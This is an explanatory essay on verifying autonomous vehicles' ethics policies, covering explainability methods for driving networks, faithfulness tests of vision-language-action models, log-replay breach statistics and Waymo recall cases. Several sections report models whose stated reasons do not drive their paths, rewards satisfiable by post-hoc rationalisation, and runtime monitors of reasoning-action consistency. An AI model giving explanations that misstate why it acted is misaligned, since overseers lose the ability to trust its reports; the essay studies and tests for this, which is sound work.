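Some people doubt that a vehicle's decisions need explanations. Human drivers are allowed on the road even though they often can't say why they left a cyclist one metre instead of two, and the reasons they give afterwards may be guesses. If a developer could show that its vehicles injure 80% fewer cyclists than human drivers, keeping those vehicles off the road because their logs are incomplete might seem perverse. Zerilli and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

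They are right about human testimony. After the Tempe crash, for example, the operator told investigators that she had not been using her phones beforehand, but records showed that one of them had been streaming a television programme. They are also right that an explanation doesn't have to describe every calculation. In their view, it should give the kind of reasons that people use to justify actions to one another. The one-sentence explanation for the cyclist does this without mentioning neurons. Nearly everyone should also prefer a safe vehicle with poor logs to a dangerous one with excellent logs.

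But crash rates don't show whether a vehicle follows its ethics policy. An 80% fall would be very good news for cyclists, but it wouldn't show whether the policy had caused it, or whether the remaining crashes mainly involved children. A developer that publishes "no one counts for less because of age" has made a claim about how the vehicle decides, so it needs evidence about those decisions. Crash rates alone would perhaps be enough if the developer made no claim about its principles.

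Collecting enough evidence from crash rates is also slow. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States. Those drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n bound used for swap tests gives the same result, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 500 miles a day, would cover the distance in about 18 months. The developer may update the software many times in that period, and each update could change how much room the vehicles leave. Showing this for cyclists alone would take longer, because most of those miles involve no cyclist.

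The comparison with human drivers also fails because a whole fleet shares the same software, so finding out why one automated vehicle failed is worth much more than finding out why one human driver did. A table of crash rates would count Tempe as one death. But from that one crash, using the logs and Uber's account of its design, investigators found that the system discarded tracking histories, paused before braking and made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

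## Explaining end-to-end models and models that state reasons

A modular system can list the options it rejected and the score it gave each one, but an end-to-end model can't, because it never calculates them in a readable form. If the vehicle waits behind the cyclist, the model has no stored figure for the risk to her or the weight of the 8-second delay.

Engineers can recover some of the alternatives. Many recent models generate a path by refining random noise, so they can produce a different path each time. If an engineer runs the same scene 100 times and the car waits in 70 of the paths and passes in 30, the two options were evidently close, but the counts don't show what made waiting more likely. Other networks score a list of candidate paths, usually giving each a single number that doesn't separate the cyclist's safety from the passengers' time.

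Researchers have tried several methods to fill this gap. The methods differ mainly in whether the driving decision depends on the explanation or the explanation merely comes with it.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of a camera image that influenced the network's output. To make the simplest kind, an engineer calculates how much the planned speed would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. If the vehicle slows behind the cyclist and the map highlights her legs and back wheel, an observer might naturally conclude that the vehicle slowed for her.

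Some saliency maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for image-recognition networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers and redrew the map. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could not learn what the images showed. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases. Plain gradient maps and those from Grad-CAM, a popular method, passed these checks, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

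The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that picks out outlines. Such a map could highlight a cyclist convincingly even if the network had never learned what a cyclist is. A developer that wants to use attribution maps as evidence should repeat these checks on its own driving network.

A map that passes still doesn't show how the network used the pixels. A bright patch on the cyclist's jacket could appear because the network slows the vehicle for her, or because it uses her to locate the edge of the lane. The map also measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, which may have little to do with what would happen if she weren't there. Maps are more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. A bright patch on a roadside advertisement gives an engineer something to investigate, but one on the cyclist doesn't show that her safety had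 any priority.

### Readable steps inside the network

Some end-to-end models output readable intermediate results along with the path. UniAD, a research model from 2023, outputs detected road users, a map and predicted movements, although engineers train all its parts together as one network. These outputs help an engineer check whether the network can detect the cyclist. But the parts mostly pass learned numerical features to one another rather than the readable results, so a correct box around her doesn't prove that the planning part used her position.

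In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores concepts that people can understand, such as "close to cyclist", and its last stage computes the path using only those scores. An engineer can then change one score by hand and see whether the path changes.

In September 2026, a team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, led by Eoin Kenny, published a system of this kind in *Nature*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team inserted a module called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) into the middle of an existing learned planner and made the planner's final part use the module's concepts. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the vehicle drive worse. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside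 the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving capability differed by less than 1% when the team compared CW-Net with leading driving algorithms. A small average difference could hide a larger one in rare scenes, so a developer should measure the difference separately for scenes with cyclists.

The team tested CW-Net on a real vehicle with an experimental planner. The vehicle kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone, but the vehicle still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

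The vehicle also stopped reliably for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net's display indicated that it wasn't. Tomov explains that the vehicle detected the cyclist, but the planner didn't base its decisions on that, and a backup safety system braked instead. MIT News adds that the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision. To anyone at the roadside, the vehicle appeared to follow a policy of protecting cyclists.

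These cases are good evidence that the concepts a model uses to reach a decision can expose a false explanation that people find plausible. But those concepts don't make the whole network readable. A neural network produces the concept scores, and CW-Net does not explain why that network scored "close to cyclist" at 0.8 instead of 0.3.

The scores can also carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network scores "close to cyclist" at 0.83 for adults and 0.81 for children at the same distance. The last stage could learn to use that small difference and leave children less room, even though the list of concepts doesn't include age. An engineer can test for this by rounding every score to yes or no and checking whether the vehicle drives differently. If leakage is small, a manufacturer could use a short list of concepts in the EU's required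 description of how each variable affects the system, which would be more useful than writing "images affect the path".

Engineers can also search for concepts in a network that has no bottleneck. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) presents a method that links concepts an end-to-end model has learned to its predictions and lets engineers alter them. The predictions often depended on correlations that weren't necessarily causal. For example, a network might slow down when it detects a painted cycle lane, because cyclists often appeared in those lanes in the training data. It would then seem to be slowing for cyclists, but it wouldn't slow for one on a street without a cycle lane.

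### The first written explanations

Most people find a written reason easier to understand than a map or a list of scores. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built an early driving network that produced written explanations. They distinguished introspective explanations, which are based on the internal workings of the controller (the network that drives), from rationalisations, which are based only on what the controller did.

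Their controller used attention, a mechanism that gives some regions of an image more weight than others. To produce introspective explanations, they trained a separate text generator to attend to the same regions as the controller, and for rationalisations they left out this link. Matching the regions makes the text more likely to mention something that mattered, but doesn't guarantee it. Both networks could attend to the area around the cyclist, and the text could mention her even though the controller used only the lane marking beside her.

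Kim and colleagues trained the text generator on BDD-X, a dataset they created from nearly 7,000 driving videos. People watched each video and described what the car did and why. They weren't the drivers, so they had to guess the reasons from the footage. Even the introspective version therefore learned to explain driving from viewers' after-the-fact interpretations.

More recent training data can have the same weakness. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes an automated process that identifies what the car did in a recorded drive, prompts several vision-language models (which process both images and text) for likely reasons, and keeps the reason most consistent with the scene. *XCoT-VLA* acknowledges that the same movement can have different causes. If a driver slowed down to read a house number while a cyclist was ahead, the training data would probably give the cyclist as the reason.

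Automatic labelling can also go wrong when the images contain enough information. To build *CausalDriveBench*, a test of causal reasoning, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 identify what was influencing the vehicle in each of 3,189 scenes. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the results, most often because the model had treated something merely visible as a cause. The researchers add that their prompts may have been partly responsible. A developer who trained a driving model on reasons produced this way, without a comparable human review, would be teaching it to give wrong reasons.

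### Models that output reasons and a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text as input, and outputs text and a driving path. Developers usually build one from a general vision-language model. In the cyclist example, a VLA might output "Slow down for the cyclist because an oncoming car leaves no room to pass", followed by a path along which the vehicle slows down.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models are the most studied example. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained the first one. Software and human reviewers produced a dataset of short explanations, each linking a driving decision to its causes, which Nvidia calls a "Chain of Causation". Nvidia trained a vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, on these examples and attached a separate network that generates the path. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on another reasoning model's grades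 of the explanations and on whether explanation and path agreed. Nvidia reports that this stage improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

A 37% improvement in agreement means little without the starting level, since it could be a rise from 50% to about 69% or from 70% to 96%. More importantly, rewarding agreement doesn't require the path to depend on the explanation. The system can also earn the reward by choosing a path first and then producing an explanation that fits it.

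Alpamayo's design makes this possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the path generator has access to everything the language model has processed, including the camera images, the vehicle's recent movement and the written explanation. It could slow down for the cyclist from the images alone. In the initial training, the language model learns to reproduce the reference explanation and the path generator learns to reproduce the recorded path. The explanation and the path are normally consistent in the training data, so the generator can do well whether or not it uses the text.

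Other models connect text and path differently:

- AutoVLA (2025) outputs its reasoning and then a series of action tokens, each standing for a short movement. The text comes before the tokens in the same sequence, so it can influence every one of them. Its developers also trained it to skip lengthy reasoning in simple scenes, which means that routine encounters with cyclists may come with no detailed explanation.
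- ORION (2025) answers a series of questions about the scene, but its path generator receives an internal numerical summary instead of the text.

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some designs generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. The explanation can then be coherent but have played no part in the decision. A practical reason to weaken the link between text and path is that generating long text is too slow for real-time driving.

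### How often the reason and the path agree

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, each consisting of an explanation and a path, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each explanation without looking at the path. Fifty were unreliable, 43 of them at least partly because they relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Only 74 of the 150 outputs (49%) had both a reliable explanation and a matching path.

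The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe an ordinary day's driving, but the differences between situations are still informative. Explanations that involved following a vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. Deciding whether to pass a cyclist with a car approaching is more like changing lanes or yielding, because it involves judging lanes and gaps.

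Paths that did not match the stated manoeuvre were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). Yu and colleagues therefore built a runtime monitor in which another language model judges whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. Giving this judge the path's position relative to the lane, as well as its raw coordinates, improved its F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the model used. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a monitor scoring 0.82 would catch about 21 of the 26 mismatches and raise about 5 false alarms.

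But people had already removed the unreliable explanations by hand. A vehicle on the road would have to remove them itself, or the monitor might approve a dangerous path because it matched a dangerous explanation.

Training a model to drive more accurately doesn't necessarily fix its explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared several training methods, using a Gemini model to judge consistency. Rewarding accurate paths cut path error by about a third compared with training on examples alone, and raised overall consistency from 28% to 43%. Using a vision-language model as a judge during training raised consistency to 58%, with only about 3% more path error than the accuracy reward. Developers can apparently get much more consistent explanations with a small loss of accuracy, but they have to train for consistency.

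All these figures measure agreement, which isn't the same as faithfulness. Suppose a model slows down whenever the road narrows, then outputs a sentence about the most prominent object in view. On a narrow street with a cyclist ahead, it would always slow down and output "Slow down for the cyclist". The text and path would agree perfectly, but the vehicle would slow down even if the cyclist weren't there.

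### A test of whether the stated reason is faithful

To find out, a tester can change the scene and the text separately. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h comes up behind the cyclist, and the model outputs "Slow down for the cyclist" together with a path that slows to 20 km/h. The tester removes the cyclist from the images, and also replaces the text that the path generator receives. With invented results, the four combinations might look like this:

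| Camera images | Text | Planned speed after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist present | "Slow down for the cyclist" | 20 km/h |
| Cyclist present | "Keep speed, the road is clear" | 24 km/h |
| Cyclist removed | "Slow down for the cyclist" | 44 km/h |
| Cyclist removed | "Keep speed, the road is clear" | 48 km/h |

Removing the cyclist raises the planned speed by 24 km/h whichever text the generator receives, while changing the text raises it by only 4 km/h. The vehicle was therefore slowing for the cyclist, and the text had little effect. If the numbers were reversed, the text would be the main cause of the slowing, and the tester would have to find out what had produced the text. If neither change made much difference, the vehicle would be slowing for some other reason, perhaps a red light.

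The tester should remove the cyclist's shadow and reflection along with the cyclist. A separate run should remove something irrelevant, such as a litter bin, to see how much the editing itself alters the path. Rewording the text without changing its meaning provides a similar control. If the model uses random numbers, the tester should repeat each run. The model also takes the vehicle's recent movement as input, so if the vehicle has already started braking, the model may plan to keep braking after the cyclist is removed. It is better to test the moment just before the vehicle slows down.

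A path generator that relies mostly on the images may be safer when the text is false, even though its explanations are less faithful. A vehicle should not speed up towards a visible cyclist just because a sentence wrongly describes the road as clear. The tester can avoid this conflict between safety and faithfulness by using two texts that are both safe to follow in the scene. If the nearest oncoming car is 300 metres away, for example, the vehicle could reasonably follow either "Stay behind the cyclist" or "Pass with 1.6 metres of clearance". If it takes the same path with both, the choice between them doesn't depend on the text.

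### What the experiments found

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the stated reasoning affects the path in several of these models. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless characters, or rewrote it to give a different decision. They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the effect of the text as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

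| Model | Text deleted | Different decision in the text | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

ORION was tested on a different set of scenes, and changing the decision in its text had no more effect than rewording it. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than making it wrong, which suggests that the model needs some text in that position but makes less use of its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning in all three kinds of edit that changed it, but a different decision moved its path by an average of only 0.64 metres beyond the effect of rewording, compared with 3.28 metres when the cameras went blank. A 0.64-metre shift matters to a cyclist, since the narrow and wide passes differ by only 0.7 metres. But the average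 includes movement along the road as well as sideways, so it doesn't show how much room she would gain or lose.

For AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues also edited out the object each explanation had named. The new explanations stopped citing the missing object, so the models weren't just repeating stock phrases. But the path didn't always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

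Alpamayo looks worst in the last column of the table. When its explanation mentioned moving left or right, the path ended up on that side about half the time, which is no better than chance. This probably exaggerates the problem, because Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on, and a vehicle that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up further right if the road bends that way. Yu and colleagues added lane positions to their monitor for this reason. AutoVLA's high score may also be misleading. The model receives a driving instruction as input, so its text and path could agree because both follow the instruction.

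A model's text can agree more closely with its actions than another model's does, yet influence them less. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), ORION's text agreed closely with its actions but did not cause them, while Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less closely but did affect the vehicle's actions. A developer who measured only agreement would have concluded that ORION's explanations were more faithful.

Chembu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced its reasoning with explanations that called for incompatible actions, and its path did not change. But they tried this on only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded driving events and ran the models three times with different random settings. The larger experiment is better evidence, so the text probably has some influence on Alpamayo 1.5, but much less than the images.

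Yu and colleagues also describe a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor data going into Alpamayo-R1. The model's path changed 5.3 times as much when its explanation changed as when the explanation stayed the same. A change in the explanation could therefore be a good alarm, but this result isn't evidence that the explanation controls the path, because a disturbance large enough to change one would probably change the other.

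Accurate driving isn't evidence of good reasoning either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what was influencing the vehicle and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, but the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of its errors may be formatting errors. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was only −0.1. A sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but a developer can't assume that a model that plans accurate paths also reasons correctly about them.

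### Which ethical claims these methods can support

Suppose a developer with an end-to-end planner wants to make claims about how its vehicle treats cyclists. Each method gets it a different distance:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map that passes the sanity checks | This part of the image influenced the path | The vehicle slowed to protect the cyclist |
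| Intermediate outputs | The network can detect the cyclist | The planner used her position |
| Concept bottleneck with little leakage | "Close to cyclist" contributed to the decision to slow | The vehicle left her enough room |
| Stated reason without a faithfulness test | The model can produce a suitable explanation | The explanation is true |
| Stated reason that passes repeated faithfulness tests | In scenes like these, the cyclist and the stated reason both affect the path | This particular explanation is complete |

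None of these methods is well suited to showing that "no one counts for less because of age", because an explanation that never mentions age doesn't prove that age had no effect. Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that general language models gave answers in line with social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. A driving model could likewise leave less room for a child cyclist than for an adult and output "Pass the cyclist because the road is clear" for both. The developer still needs a swap test to find out whether age affects how the vehicle drives.

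A separate rule-based checker can compensate for an opaque planner when the claim is that the vehicle's conduct stays within a limit. If the checker rejects every path that comes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, an assessor doesn't need to know why the network proposed such a path. Like any supervisor, the checker needs accurate data on the cyclist's position and a safe alternative path, but a developer could test both without examining the planner's internals.

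The checker can't make up for the planner when the claim is about the planner's reasons. Motional's backup system protected the cyclist, but a claim that the planner had learned to protect cyclists would have been false. The checker also doesn't control which of the allowed paths the planner chooses. If the nearest oncoming car is 300 metres away, both waiting and the wide pass meet the requirements. A network could wait behind adults and overtake children every time, and the checker would approve every path.

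## Comparing conduct on the road with the written policy

If a fleet treats child cyclists differently from adult cyclists, the pattern will appear in its records, even if its vehicles stayed within the limits every time they overtook one. A developer can look for such patterns by comparing what its vehicles did on the road with each ethical requirement.

### Replaying the logs

In a log replay, a program checks recorded trips against a written requirement. For the cyclist requirement, it finds each time a vehicle overtook a cyclist in a town, calculates the smallest gap and marks a breach if that gap was below 1.5 metres. It should also record the size of the shortfall, because a gap of 1.45 metres is a different problem from one of 0.7 metres.

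The developer then divides the number of breaches by the number of opportunities to commit one. Kilometres are a poor measure of opportunity, since a vehicle can drive all day on a motorway without meeting a cyclist. Passes are a better measure, but the breach rate per pass can fall even when the vehicles pass more cyclists too closely than before. This can happen if a fleet that used to wait behind cyclists starts to overtake wherever there is plenty of room, which adds many easy passes. The developer should therefore also report breaches per cyclist encountered.

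Next, engineers sort the breaches by cause, fix the causes and check the new records. They have to repeat this after every software update, because a change unrelated to cyclists can still alter how the vehicles behave around them.

Engineers can also run new software on old recordings before they release it, to see which decisions change. This works well until the new version does something the recorded vehicle didn't. If it pulls out to overtake, for example, the oncoming driver in the recording won't brake for it. From then on, they need a simulation of how other people would react, or records from the road after release.

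### Breach rates before and after an update

Suppose a fleet passes 40,000 cyclists before an update and leaves less than 1.5 metres in 120 cases. After the update, it passes 20,000 and leaves less than 1.5 metres in 90. The breach rate rose from 0.30% to 0.45%, but a manager who looked only at the counts might report an improvement.

To find out whether chance could explain the rise, assume that the update changed nothing. The best estimate of the common rate is then 210 breaches in 60,000 passes, or 0.35%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two rates, is:

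> **√(0.0035 × 0.9965 × (1/40,000 + 1/20,000)) ≈ 0.00051**

The standard error of the difference is 0.051 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.15 points is about 2.9 times as large. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 300 comparisons, so it is an unlikely explanation. But a developer who checks 40 requirements after each update should expect about two of them to differ by more than two standard errors even if the vehicle's conduct has not changed.

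The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent, but real breaches often aren't. For example, NHTSA investigated Teslas that ran red lights while using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Several of these incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. If 30 of the 90 close passes happened at one badly mapped bend, they would be closer to one fault than to 30 separate faults.

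Even if chance doesn't explain the rise, the update may not have caused it. Suppose the vehicles pass too closely in 1.1% of cases on narrow streets and 0.1% on wide ones, both before and after the update. If the share of passes on narrow streets grows from 20% to 35%, the overall rate rises from 0.30% to 0.45%. This could happen if the developer expanded into an older part of town. The developer should therefore compare passes on streets of similar width, or run both versions of the software on the same recordings.

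### When the vehicle's own sensors measure its compliance

Log replay can miss breaches because the program uses the same estimate of the cyclist's position as the planner did. If perception places her 40 centimetres too far away, the program counts a 1.2-metre pass as compliant. If perception misses her completely, the log contains no pass, so the program counts neither a breach nor an opportunity. An update that makes perception worse could therefore lower the recorded breach rate.

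The developer can reduce this problem by reprocessing the saved sensor data with slower, more accurate software, which can also use images from after the pass. This may find a cyclist whom the vehicle detected late, but it won't reveal a misaligned sensor. To detect that, someone has to measure from outside the vehicle, for example with roadside cameras or distance sensors on volunteers' bicycles.

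Suppose the logs show a breach rate of 0.45%. The developer checks 2,000 passes logged as compliant against roadside camera footage and finds that 10 were closer than 1.5 metres. That adds another 0.5%, so the real breach rate is about 0.95%, more than twice the recorded rate. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten cases, but it is much better than assuming that the logs are right.

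Outsiders' recordings can show that a vehicle breached a policy, but rarely how often breaches happen. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened an evaluation of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. Even if the videos are accurate, they can't show how often the vehicles speed, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many school zones the vehicles drove through.

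### Sorting breaches by cause

Engineers can sort breaches by where the link between the policy and the vehicle's conduct broke:

| Cause | How it could affect the cyclist | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Vague requirement | The requirement asks for "enough room", and an engineer chose 1 metre | The vehicle did what the engineer specified |
| Outweighed cost | The penalty for delay exceeds the penalty for a close pass | The planner rejected a safer option because it scored worse |
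| Missed detection | Perception misses her or misjudges her position | The saved images disagree with the list of detected objects |
| Habit learned from human drivers | The network copies local drivers who pass at 1 metre | The close passes resemble those in the training data |
| Conditions outside the design domain | Snow narrows the street more than the developer had planned for | The weather or road was outside the stated limits |
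| Remote operator | A helper in an office approves a pass after misreading the image | The messages include the approval |
| Update | A new prediction method wrongly expects her to turn off | The breaches begin with the new version |

A breach can have more than one cause. An update usually explains when the breaches began, while another cause in the table explains how they happen, so the developer should record both.

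When a requirement is vague, people can disagree after a collision about whether the vehicle breached it. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. Waymo stated that the vehicle had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

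Waymo's comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared, but the agency is also asking about the vehicle's speed beforehand. At 15 mph instead of 17, the same braking would have stopped the vehicle before it reached her, assuming she had been in the same place. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. Whether 17 mph was a breach depends on what speed "appropriate caution" required, and nobody can determine that from a log until someone specifies the required speed.

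Flooded roads are an example near the edge of the design domain. In May 2026 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its vehicles might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. These changes reduce how often the vehicles encounter floods, but not how they respond to them.

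### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo made a broader claim in an October 2025 statement, quoted by the trade publication School Bus Fleet, that "driving safely around children has always been one of Waymo's highest priorities".

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo vehicle came out of a side street and stopped for the bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

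In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had features to keep a vehicle from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. These features caused no trouble at school buses until a release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the vehicle could drive on to clear the way. The update had therefore allowed the sensible aim of letting buses through to outweigh the more important aim of waiting for a stopped school bus.

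Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its vehicles passed school buses with the stop arm out. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Running the August release on recorded school-bus stops might have revealed the fault earlier, since the change was in the software.

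Outsiders found many of the breaches too. The Austin school district's buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the evidence didn't depend on Waymo's sensors. The head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo on 24 November, citing 19 incidents that the district had documented and asking whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

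The fix did not end the breaches. School Bus Fleet reports that five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some vehicles may not have received it yet. An incident on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

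The vehicle had behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so correcting the planner's priorities could not have prevented this breach. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. One question for the agency is why a single mistaken reply was enough to let a stopped vehicle proceed. US Senator Markey (2026) looked into remote assistance, found that companies have different rules for the staff who provide it, and urged NHTSA to investigate the practice.

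In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. The causes of those later incidents are mostly undisclosed, and finding them is one of the inquiry's aims. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That record is encouraging but incomplete, because the period includes the summer holidays and a breach doesn't always lead to a citation, as with the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

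A breach rate would be more informative, but outsiders can't calculate it. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as writing that its vehicles safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". This is roughly the right kind of denominator, but it isn't an exact number and doesn't separate buses that were loading children from buses that were just driving.

Human drivers also break this rule. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison is relevant to whether Waymo's vehicles make the streets more dangerous, but less relevant to whether they follow a policy of giving children high priority, because matching drivers who ignore the stop arm wouldn't satisfy that policy.

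### Waymo and freeway construction zones

No written ethical principle covers the construction-zone case as specifically as the one about children, so the natural standard is that vehicles should obey closure signs and cones, which protect road workers as well as passengers. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one vehicle in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the vehicles recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, so the April measures had not solved the wider problem, even if they helped in Phoenix.

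Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how it learned of these events, but at least one passenger publicly described a similar experience. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduces his post of 19 May, which says that his Waymo had "blasted through cones" and swerved around huge trucks. In its public statement at the time, Waymo referred only to "recent technical learnings". The recall filing in June was more specific, which suggests that the legal duty to report a defect led the company to disclose more than public attention did.

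The filing leaves the cause partly open. It attributes the behaviour to vehicles giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. For the Phoenix ramps, Waymo reported that the vehicles had not recognised the signs. For the Bay Area, the "and/or" makes it unclear to outsiders how many of the seven vehicles detected the construction zone and drove into it anyway. The filing also does not name the other hazards they were avoiding.

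This difference affects what a reviewer should conclude about the policy. If the vehicles failed to recognise the cones, the developer needs to improve their perception, and their priorities may have been fine. If they recognised the cones but ranked them below some other danger, the ranking was wrong. Waymo's new software addresses both possibilities. It recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one.

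Waymo finished updating its driverless vehicles on 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the vehicles returned to freeways in late July after a pause that began in May, but the filing dates the first resumed freeway operations to 25 June. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fix has held, because the filing gives no count of the construction zones the vehicles met before or after it.

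### Interference with first responders

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency preemptively rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

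The letter does not name a company, give the number of incidents or explain their causes. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests the details point to Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. But the largest fleet would probably have the most incidents even if its breach rate were no higher than other fleets'. Without a named developer, nobody can compare the conduct with a particular ethics policy.

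NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In the engineering standard on hazards that arise without a fault, this term covers both an incomplete specification and a system that doesn't perform well enough. It could therefore apply to a developer that never wrote a requirement about fire hoses or to one whose perception system can't detect them. The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but its letter included no measure of whether a solution has worked.

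Log replay would also have trouble counting opportunities here, because a vehicle that doesn't recognise an emergency scene won't record that it met one. Fire and ambulance services record where and when they respond to calls, and a developer could match these records with its vehicles' positions to find encounters that the software missed.

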